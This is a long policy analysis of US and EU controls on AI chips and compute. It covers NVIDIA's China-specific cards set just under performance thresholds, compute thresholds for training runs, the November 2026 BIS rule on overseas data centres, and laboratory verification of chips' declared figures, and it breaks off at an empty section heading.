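A card's shape is harder to fake than its marketing. In the Russian hardware review *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, Воробьев (2026) tested a gaming card that measured 33 by 14 centimetres, filled three slots and drew up to 576 watts. Its cooler had to run very loudly to cope. Nobody would design a card like this for an eight-card server. But the shape is a feature of the card rather than the chip, and a workshop can move the chip to a different board.

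The entry covers integrated circuits, so it is unclear whether "designed" refers to the die or the finished product. NVIDIA used the same die design, AD102, in the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L20 data-centre chip. If BIS looked only at the silicon, it could conclude that NVIDIA had designed every AD102 partly for data centres. In practice, the classification seems to follow the finished product, so a vendor can use the same die in one product that is classified as a data-centre chip and another that is not.

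### From the RTX 4090 to the RTX PRO 5500

The RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 as NVIDIA's fastest gaming card. It performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 5,285, so the October 2023 rule covered it even though it was a gaming product. Within about ten weeks NVIDIA announced the RTX 4090 D for China, with 456 Tensor Cores enabled instead of 512. This lowered the TPP to 4,707, which is 1.9% under the limit.

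NVIDIA designed the card to fall just under the threshold, and customers lost little. The memory was the same, and NVIDIA put the loss of speed in games at about 5%. A clock speed of 2.57 GHz instead of the advertised 2.52 would bring the card to the 4,800 threshold, and gaming cards often run faster than advertised.

NVIDIA gained more from the exemption than it lost from the reduction. The L20, which uses the same die design, had to stay below a TPP of about 1,950 to avoid all the tiers. The RTX 4090 D's TPP is almost two and a half times that limit.

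NVIDIA did the same with the next generation. The figures below are calculated from NVIDIA's published specifications, except the TPP of the RTX PRO 5500, which is inferred from the fact that the card is export-compliant.

| Card | TPP | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 | 1,008 |
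| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 | 1,344 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Probably just under 4,800 | Probably about 6.3 | 84 | 1,398 |

The RTX 5090 D, launched in January 2025, has the same 21,760 general-purpose cores as the RTX 5090. NVIDIA reduced only its AI rate, by 29%. After the April 2025 letters on memory bandwidth, NVIDIA replaced the card in August with the V2, which has less and slower memory. The V2's bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s is under the press-reported limit of 1,400 GB/s. Воробьев found the V2 only about 5% slower than the RTX 5090, and only at high resolutions. Its restrictions matter mainly to people running AI models.

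The V2 is still on sale in China. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in June that the card maker Colorful had denied that China had banned it and was launching new versions.

The RTX PRO 5500 appeared in September 2026. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports that the card was listed at $17,999 and uses the same chip configuration as the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999. The extra $16,000 mostly buys 52 GB more memory. Few games could use it, but it's enough to keep a large language model on one card.

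### Gaming and workstation cards in data centres

Chinese companies use these cards for AI on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs to make up for a shortage of AI computing power. A week later, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each. Chinese orders totaled over six million cards.

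GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent shops in China that salvage chips from dead boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Such workshops also sell RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 GB of memory, twice the original amount, and with thinner coolers that fit in servers. These changes remove two of the features that made the card a gaming product, but NVIDIA never designed or marketed the modified version.

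The cards do have limits for AI work. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples takes 70 GB at 8 bits, so it needs at least three RTX 5090 D V2 cards but fits on one RTX PRO 5500. With 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the RTX PRO 5500 could generate at most 20 tokens a second for one user, which is less than half the H100's rate and slow but usable for a chatbot.

Training is harder because NVIDIA's recent gaming and workstation cards have no NVLink. They exchange data over PCIe at up to 64 GB/s in each direction, a seventh of the H100's NVLink speed. In the earlier example of one layer split across eight chips, a card with a TPP of 4,750 would take about 0.67 microseconds per token to do the arithmetic and 0.89 to send its results. The buyers seem to have taken this into account, since Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*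 that the three companies want the cards mainly for running models.

Cooling is the easiest limit to get around. Eight RTX PRO 5500s draw 4,800 watts, not counting the rest of the server, so a data centre needs strong airflow, but a company spending billions of dollars on cards can pay for that.

For now, supply limits these sales more than US rules do. NVIDIA has told partners that they may get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for, according to Reuters' sources, and in November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reported a much lower figure. One per cent of that order is about 61,000 cards, and the exemption would allow that many or three million. If each card has a TPP of 4,750, 61,000 cards would match the peak processing power of about 18,000 H100s, and three million would match about 900,000.

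### Evidence against the seller's description

The order book is the best evidence a regulator could get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have fewer than half a million employees between them, so three million workstation cards would be more than six per employee. BIS could ask NVIDIA for its sales by customer, its sales presentations, and records of any help its engineers gave customers in fitting the cards into servers. It could also check whether server makers offer the card in racks and whether cloud companies rent it out by the hour.

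Most of this evidence shows how customers use a card, but the test is how the seller designed and marketed it. NVIDIA could answer that it built a workstation card and that cloud companies chose to buy it. That answer gets weaker if NVIDIA negotiates the orders itself, since offering a product to data centre owners looks a lot like marketing it for data centres. The text of the BIS entry does not settle the point.

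The 2022 controls on supercomputers don't depend on how a chip is labeled. They also cover many less powerful chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a Chinese machine above the 32-bit limit of 200 petaFLOP/s. The RTX 5090 reaches about 105 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits, so about 1,900 cards would be enough. It is debatable whether a hall of separate servers answering chatbot requests counts as one supercomputer.

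### Replacing the test, or keeping it

BIS could delete the exemption and apply the density tiers to every chip. Relabelling a chip would then no longer avoid the rules, but the RTX 5070 would need a licence. The RTX 5080, with a TPP of about 3,600 on 378 square millimetres, would have to lose 56% of its AI rate to get below 1,600. Gamers might be affected less than that suggests, since the RTX 5090 D lost 29% of its AI rate and kept all its graphics cores. But vendors would need special Chinese versions of most of their range, and the limits would work only if nobody could restore the lost AI speed. Ning and Wentzlaff's proposal for architectural limits is a more careful technical test, because it targets features that AI needs and games don't.

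A less burdensome technical change would be to limit the memory of exempt cards. A limit of 32 GB would have allowed the RTX 5090 D and excluded the RTX PRO 5500. Workshops could still add memory afterwards, but rebuilding three million cards by hand would be much harder than rebuilding a few thousand. The limit would hurt Chinese film studios, engineers and hospitals that need workstation cards with more memory.

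A list of banned products wouldn't work, because NVIDIA responded to the effective ban on the RTX 4090 by adding a letter to the name and switching off some cores. A list of permitted products is much safer, since a new card would stay off it until BIS had reviewed it. BIS would have to record each card's figures as well as its name, as it does to identify products under its January 2026 rule. It already has a committee that vets chip designers for its approved list, weighing their compliance record, ownership and volume of trade. Reviews of gaming cards would have to be faster, because several vendors launch new ones every year and a six-month delay would take up a large part of a card's time on sale.

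For false descriptions, US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, which on $35 billion of orders could reach $70 billion. But NVIDIA's description of the RTX PRO 5500 may be true, and BIS can't fine a company for a true statement. To make penalties useful, BIS would have to change what the seller promises. It could require the seller to certify that it doesn't know, and has no good reason to believe, that the buyer will install the cards in a data centre. A seller would then find it very hard to certify a cloud company's direct order for a million cards. Buyers could split their orders among shell companies, but they would have to lie to do it, and BIS can prosecute them for that.

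The reason to keep some purpose test is that millions of people buy these cards to play games. A student in Chengdu with an RTX 5070 is no threat, and a licence requirement would prevent that student from buying the card. Colorful and the other companies that build cards around NVIDIA's chips would lose most of their business, and AMD and Intel, which also sell gaming cards, would lose sales. The orders for the RTX PRO 5500 don't weaken this argument much, because nobody bought those cards for games. BIS could protect gamers by exempting only consumer products, a category its notification guidance already mentions, and by withdrawing the exemption from any buyer that orders more than a few hundred cards.

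## Compute thresholds for models and data centres

A government that cannot rely on limits for individual chips can instead limit the total operations a developer uses to train a model, or the total capacity a data centre supplies to certain customers. Splitting the same computing power across more, weaker chips doesn't change either total. But both totals depend on the peak rates listed on the chips' datasheets, and developers have their own ways of lowering the totals.

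### The numbers in the laws

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

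President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the higher number. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), since rescinded, also used 10²⁶ for its control on exporting the weights of closed models.

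The executive order had a second threshold, for computing clusters. Companies had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, if its network ran faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order set no bit length, so the number of chips that reached the threshold depended on which datasheet rate the owner used:

| Chip | Bit length | Chips needed for 10²⁰ operations per second |
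|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | About 101,000 |
| H100 | 8 | About 50,500 |
| B300 | 8 | About 22,200 |
| B300 | 4 | About 7,100 |

A company with 20,000 B300s would have been 10% under the threshold counting 8-bit operations, but at almost three times the threshold counting 4-bit operations. It could have argued that 4-bit operations are not "for training AI", which was mostly true in 2023. TPP avoids this argument because exporters have to use the bit length that gives the highest result.

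The network condition was harder to exploit, because slowing an H100 server's 400-gigabit network cards to 100 gigabits per second would have made training much slower. Splitting the cluster between two neighbouring buildings was an easier way to stay under the threshold, because the order counted only machines in the same data centre.

### Counting the operations in a training run

The European Commission explained how to count training operations in its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. One of its methods starts from the hardware:

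operations = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak rate of each chip and U is the average utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H200s for 90 days. Each chip has a peak of 989.5 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster could perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35% utilisation it performs 2.7 × 10²⁵, well over the EU threshold. At 10% it performs 7.7 × 10²⁴ and falls below. It reaches the threshold at about 13% utilisation.

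The peak rate can move the answer even further:

| Peak rate the developer uses | Rate per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Operations at 35% | Operations at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general-purpose cores | 34 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 16-bit, dense | 989.5 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

The Act's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't specify a bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 64-bit one. This matters less than it appears from the table, because utilisation is a share of a particular peak. If each chip performs 350 trillion operations per second, its utilisation is 35% of the 16-bit peak or 18% of the 8-bit peak, and multiplying either percentage by its own peak gives the same compute. The error comes from multiplying a utilisation measured against one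 peak by a different peak. A regulator can prevent it by asking for the bit length, the peak and the utilisation together.

The guidelines also allow a developer to count from the model instead. For a standard language model:

operations ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Passing each token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more. This formula uses no figures from the chip's datasheet, so it is a useful check on the first formula.

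DeepSeek's V3 illustrates the check. The model uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run's 2.788 million H800 hours were enough for 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations at the 16-bit peak, which implies 33% utilisation. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation is 17%. The operation count is the same at either precision and is a third of the EU threshold.

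Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, give a similar result. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak. A developer that claimed 10% for an ordinary pre-training run, in which a model learns from a large body of existing text, would therefore need to explain why its figure was so low.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used about 10²⁵. This tolerance is reasonable for an estimate, but it lets developers near the threshold choose the low end of the range.

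### What vendors and developers can change

A chip vendor can influence only the peak rate. If NVIDIA published a peak 10% lower for the same chip, a developer that assumed 35% utilisation would report 10% fewer operations, but one that measured its utilisation would get 39% instead of 35% and report the same number as before. NVIDIA has little reason to do this, because the legal duties fall on its customers and a high peak helps sell chips.

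Developers have more room to game the thresholds. The simplest way is to misstate utilisation. The developer's own logs would expose this, so the remedy is to require developers to keep the logs and give the regulator the right to see them.

A low reported total can also be accurate. Developers increasingly improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Generating text leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data from memory, so the chips may run far below 35% of their peak. A developer can therefore keep a large cluster busy for months and add few operations to its total.

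Developers also decide which runs belong to a model. An explanatory recital to the AI Act counts pre-training, synthetic data generation (using one model to write training text for another) and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Companies run many experiments before the final training run, and a developer could continue training from a promising one while still calling it an experiment. A regulator could check for this by asking where the final run's starting weights came from.

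Responsibility is harder to assign when a second company continues the training. The Commission generally considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, that threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, roughly the computing used to train V3.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output, reduces the count legally and by far more. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on 800,000 samples, most written by its large reasoning model, R1. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-weight model on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The small model had already gone through its own pre-training, but its total doesn't include R1's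 training, the source of much of its new ability.

The New York legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The clause would have covered only fairly large distillations, and not the example above, which would have cost much less.

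A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computing per answer, for example by letting the model reason at length or by generating a hundred answers and choosing the best. Villalobos and Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that for several techniques, ten to a hundred times more computing per answer could replace about ten times as much training. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵, at least for customers who can afford the answers. Training thresholds don't count this extra computing because it happens after training.

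### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, set out the best-known criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had written were likely to fail. Those thresholds depend on regulators predicting which abilities appear at which scale, which nobody has done reliably.

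Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above. Llama 3 8B, released the following year, took about 7 × 10²³ and did better on many tests. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered only the weaker model. Later releases strengthened her case. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

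Hooker recommended thresholds that move with the field, combined with other measures of risk. She did not propose ignoring computing altogether.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using the thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, after which evaluations can show what each model can do. They agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and shouldn't decide on its own which safety measures a developer must take. Training compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability, outsiders can check it, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous abilities need a model to test.

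The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and the force of Hooker's examples depends largely on what happens when a model exceeds the threshold. Under the AI Act, the developer of a harmless model over 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission and argue its case, which is tolerable. If exceeding the threshold triggered a ban, the examples would be a decisive objection.

Heim and Koessler's defence is weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A filter is useful only if it catches most of the models that matter, and distillation and inference-time compute both produce capable models that it misses. The Commission can designate such models, which helps, but it has to notice them first. Developers that must report a large model could also be required to report the models they distil from it, whatever their size. This would take little extra work because they already know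 which models those are.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A data centre in Malaysia could legally buy thousands of H100s and rent them to a Chinese company that could not legally buy them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations.

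BIS closed part of the gap on 19 November 2026, when its interim rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule doesn't control renting itself.

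"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined processing performance of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings, as it could have under the 2023 executive order.

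The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The limit is low compared with earlier rules. It corresponds to 757 H100s, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits. The 2023 cluster threshold was more than 130 times as high. The 2025 framework let any one buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year through a licence exception for amounts that posed no significant security risk, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The new limit is less than half that amount, though the exception was meant for buyers who raised less suspicion.

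A limit on capacity doesn't restrict how long a customer keeps the chips. At 35% utilisation, 757 H100s perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a Chinese company would need about 12 years to train a 10²⁶-operation model. It could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in about five months. The rule makes it impractical to train a leading model at one site, but a company could still train a 2024-class model or run many smaller ones.

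### Splitting contracts and sites

Whether splitting contracts works depends on whether BIS counts each customer's computing separately or adds it together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing supplied to "an entity" in one place and to "companies" in others. If the limit applies to each customer, ten Chinese companies could rent 757 H100s each in the same building, and one company could try to rent through ten subsidiaries. If BIS adds all such customers together, neither arrangement would avoid the limit. The word "aggregate" and the rule's stated purpose favour the second reading, and BIS could clarify this in one sentence after the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

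Renting through a reseller is a less effective way around the rule, because the rule covers indirect access and BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. US export rules also count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a data centre can't protect itself by not asking. A customer with a convincing shell company could still deceive it.

Splitting the work between unlinked data centres looks more promising for a Chinese company. It could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators in different countries, which would keep each operator under the limit and give the company about 120 million TPP in total. This is nearly as good as one large site for answering users' questions, because each site can serve its own users.

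Training across the ten sites would be slow over ordinary internet connections, but developers are finding ways to reduce the communication that training requires. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, groups of chips train separately and combine their results only every few hundred steps. A customer that ran such a method across the sites would have networked them itself. BIS could then argue that the sites were linked, but the operators might not know.

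Operators may also split sites on legal advice. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible compliance, but it could produce several separate facilities, each just under 12,000,000 TPP.

### Using lower-rated chips

Choosing weaker chips helps only if they don't count towards the total. The control covers only items under ECCN 3A090, except separately sold HBM, and items under related entries, such as the one for computers that contain these chips. If a chip falls outside those entries, this rule doesn't require a licence to send it to a data centre that serves Chinese customers. The table shows how many chips of each type fit under the limit and their combined memory bandwidth, assuming a TPP of 4,750 for the RTX PRO 5500.

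| Chip | Chips within 12,000,000 TPP | Combined memory bandwidth (millions of GB/s) | Covered by ECCN 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 214 | 1.7 | Yes |
| H100 | 757 | 2.5 | Yes |
| H200 | 757 | 3.6 | Yes |
| MI325X | 576 | 3.5 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 2,526 | 3.5 | Not if it is a workstation card |
| H20 | 5,067 | 20.3 | No |

The limit has no practical effect on the last two rows. A data centre could install 100,000 RTX PRO 5500s for a Chinese customer without triggering the 12,000,000 limit, because no covered chip would change hands. The density tiers and the exemption for non-data-centre products therefore determine what a rule about total computing power can count. It is less clear how the limit applies to a data centre with a mixture of chips, since the supplier of the H100s might have to include the workstation cards in the total.

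BIS could end the advantage of workstation cards by counting every chip above some small TPP, whatever its classification. The H20 would keep its advantage, because 5,067 H20s have the same total TPP as 757 H100s but eight times the memory bandwidth, and a customer who wanted to generate text would choose them. To prevent that, BIS would also need to count total memory bandwidth.

Compliant cards were already scarce when BIS issued the rule, and renting abroad had become harder. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a week before the rule that NVIDIA was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. For a big operator, a percentage quota is much looser than the BIS limit. If the quota applies to capacity, an operator with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times what the new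 rule allows without a licence.

### Exemptions and American data centres

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, because it doesn't consider them the same security threat. Companies could exploit this exemption by describing other AI work as recommender work. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models, and the same H100s can do both jobs. The data centre operator usually can't see what its customer is running, so it has to rely on the customer's description. But it can look for inconsistencies, such as a supposed recommender cluster whose chips constantly exchange data in the pattern of a large training run.

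The largest gap may be data centres in the United States. BIS writes of data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover the sale of a chip to a data centre in Virginia. In *No Red Flags*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) pointed out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. US authorities can at least inspect such a site and cut off its customers, which they couldn't easily do in Malaysia.

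The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. This requirement doesn't depend on a TPP total or on knowing the customer, so companies can't avoid it by splitting contracts.

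The restrictions seem to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Those reports don't separate the effects of the country licences and the 12,000,000 limit, and a supplier that stops shipping to a country never has to calculate an aggregate TPP.

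## Checking that a chip matches its declared figures

Every limit described so far, including the 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for data centres, depends on figures that somebody declared for a chip. For most exports, nobody outside the company checks those figures in advance. An exception is the January 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau, which requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before they leave the United States.

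### What the January 2026 rule requires

The exporter first declares five figures in its licence application: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the DRAM in the package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. It must explain any change in the specifications since the model's launch or an earlier shipment. It also commits to having a laboratory review every shipment. Without that certification, or a promise to supply it before export, the application faces a presumption of denial.

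The exporter chooses the laboratory and gives its name and address to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS doesn't approve laboratories in advance, but it sets criteria for them. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and not be controlled by a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It can't own a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export beyond its fee. It must also have the expertise to confirm that TPP, the two bandwidths and the memory capacity are "at or below" the declared figures. Peak power is missing from this list, which is odd because it is the easiest of the five figures to measure.

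In its introduction to the rule, BIS allows the laboratory to test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip, but it sets no sample size. Testing one chip is enough to detect the error if the exporter has misdescribed the whole batch in the same way. If only 10% of the chips are wrong, the laboratory has to test 29 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 1% are wrong, it has to test about 300.

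The laboratory then certifies the figures to the exporter, which must send the certificate to BIS before shipping. BIS can drop a laboratory at any time and for any reason. An exporter that was using it loses access to individual review until it names a replacement.

The rule contains no security criteria for the laboratory to apply, although the Bureau of Industry and Security described the testing as a check on "performance and security" when it announced the rule.

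### What a laboratory can measure

| Figure | Test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | Multiply dense matrices at every bit length the chip supports | Computing units or clock speeds held back in firmware |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Read and write the whole memory as fast as possible | Memory running below the speed it could reach |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Send data over every link in both directions at once | Links that are switched off |
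| Memory capacity | Fill the memory with a known pattern and read it back | Memory that the chip doesn't report |
| Peak power | Put a meter on the power supply during the matrix test | A power cap that somebody can raise later |

To measure TPP, the laboratory times the chip as it multiplies large matrices filled with non-zero numbers, so that it can't skip any multiplications. The H200's declared rate is 989.5 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. A well-tuned test might reach 850, which gives a TPP of 13,600 instead of 15,832.

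Memory tests usually get closer to the declared figure, but they measure only the speed at which the vendor has set the memory to run. The H200 has six stacks of HBM with 1,024 data connections each, which deliver 4,800 GB/s at 6.25 gigabits per second per connection. Memory makers rate this generation of HBM at up to about 9.2 gigabits per second, and at that speed six stacks would deliver about 7,070 GB/s, above the limit of 6,500. The H200's own memory circuits probably couldn't run that fast, but a laboratory would need NVIDIA's design documents to be sure.

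Testing the links takes more equipment, because the chip has to be connected to other chips. In practice the laboratory would borrow or build a full eight-chip server. The January rule doesn't cap interconnect bandwidth, so a wrong figure wouldn't get a chip past a limit, but it could affect which shipments BIS counts as the same product.

The January rule doesn't cover die area, which the 2023 performance density tiers depend on. An X-ray shows the outlines of the dies without damaging the package, so it can quickly confirm that a sample has the expected processor and number of memory stacks. For an exact area, the laboratory has to open the package and measure the die, which usually ruins the chip. NVIDIA's L20 had a die of 609 square millimetres and a density 1.9% below the limit. Measuring each side to a tenth of a millimetre would give the area to within about 0.8%, just precise enough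 to check the L20 against the limit.

### From a measured speed to a maximum

A speed test gives a lower bound on a chip's peak performance, but the rule requires an upper bound. If tests typically reach 85% of peak, a chip with a true TPP of 24,700 would score just under 21,000 and seem to qualify. Running the chip alone can therefore show that a declared figure is too low, but not that it is high enough.

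The laboratory can avoid this problem by measuring operations per cycle separately from clock speed. It can fix the clock at a low speed and multiply matrices small enough to stay in the chip's fast memory, so that neither heat nor main memory limits the result. The H200's 528 Tensor Cores perform 540,672 operations per cycle at 16 bits, so at 1 GHz the result should be just below 541 teraFLOP/s. A result close to that would show that all 528 cores are working and that no others are. Multiplying the operations per cycle by the maximum clock speed then gives the peak.

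That leaves the maximum clock speed, which firmware sets. It hardly matters for the H200, which would need a clock 33% faster to reach the limit. But the 304 computing units in AMD's MI325X each perform 2,048 operations per cycle at up to 2.1 GHz, which makes 1,307 teraFLOP/s before AMD's rounding and a TPP of about 20,900. That is only 0.4% under the limit, and another 9 MHz would put the chip over it. Almost any chip can physically run 9 MHz faster than its official maximum, so "theoretically possible" can only sensibly mean the fastest clock that the vendor's design allows anybody to select. The laboratory has to get that speed from AMD.

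### Permanent and reversible limits

Whether a declared figure will still be true in a year depends on how the vendor restricted the chip.

| Restriction | Can the customer undo it? | Can the vendor undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that the vendor never built | No | No |
| Memory stack left out of the package | No | Only by making a new chip |
| Memory chips left off the circuit board | Yes, with a skilled workshop | Yes |
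| Blown fuses that the hardware obeys | Practically never | Practically never |
| Limit in signed firmware | Rarely | Yes, with an update |
| Limit in the driver | Often | Yes, with an update |

A fuse is a tiny link on the die that the factory can burn out after the chip is made. The chip reads its fuses at startup and leaves the corresponding units off. This is about as permanent as a restriction on a finished chip can be, provided that the circuits themselves act on the fuses. If firmware reads the fuses and controls which units switch on, different firmware could enable the disabled ones. In December 2010 AMD launched the Radeon HD 6950 with 1,408 units enabled, compared with 1,536 in its more expensive sister card. Within weeks, owners of many early cards had enabled the other 128 by changing the firmware.

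Vendors now sign their firmware, and their chips won't load any version without the vendor's cryptographic signature. This makes it hard for customers to change the firmware but doesn't stop the vendor from doing so. Intel has even sold upgrades that activate features already present in its chips. In 2010 it offered a $50 code that switched on extra cache in a cheap processor, and since 2023 it has sold similar upgrades for some server chips. An AI chip vendor could do the same, although it would break the law if the upgraded chip needed a licence the vendor didn't have.

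A laboratory can't tell whether a unit has been fused off or only disabled by firmware just by running the chip, because the unit is idle either way. It would need the vendor's fuse documentation and, ideally, an unrestricted version of the same chip for comparison. BIS could ask the vendor to certify how it made each restriction. A later unlocking would then at least be evidence of a false statement.

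BIS could also check chips after the sale. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 can produce a signed report of the firmware they are running, a feature meant for customers who rent chips from somebody else. BIS could require Chinese buyers to submit these reports periodically, and could then compare them with the firmware the laboratory tested. Because BIS would be relying on NVIDIA's signature and the buyer's cooperation, this check would protect better against customers than against the vendor.

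### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The best-known attempt to restrict a chip with software is NVIDIA's mining limiter. In early 2021, people were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers and using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In late February, NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 with a limit that was supposed to halve its mining speed without slowing games. NVIDIA described the limit as a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware.

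NVIDIA's mining limiter failed in less than three weeks, and by mid-March the company had confirmed that some cards could mine at full speed. It put a reworked limiter on new cards from May, but miners recovered much of the lost speed within a few months and all of it by May 2022. Hackers who broke into NVIDIA's network in February 2022 demanded that the company remove the limiter.

NVIDIA had an incentive to make the limiter work, since it was also selling separate cards for miners. A vendor only trying to satisfy a regulator might try less hard. The customers were mostly individuals and small firms, with far less money and expertise than a Chinese cloud company. But the limiter had to detect one kind of program while leaving every other program alone, which is harder than keeping a fixed number of units switched off. The case is therefore strong evidence against trying to make a chip that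 is fast at games and slow at AI, and weaker evidence against firmware limits in general.

### Specifications that turned out to be wrong

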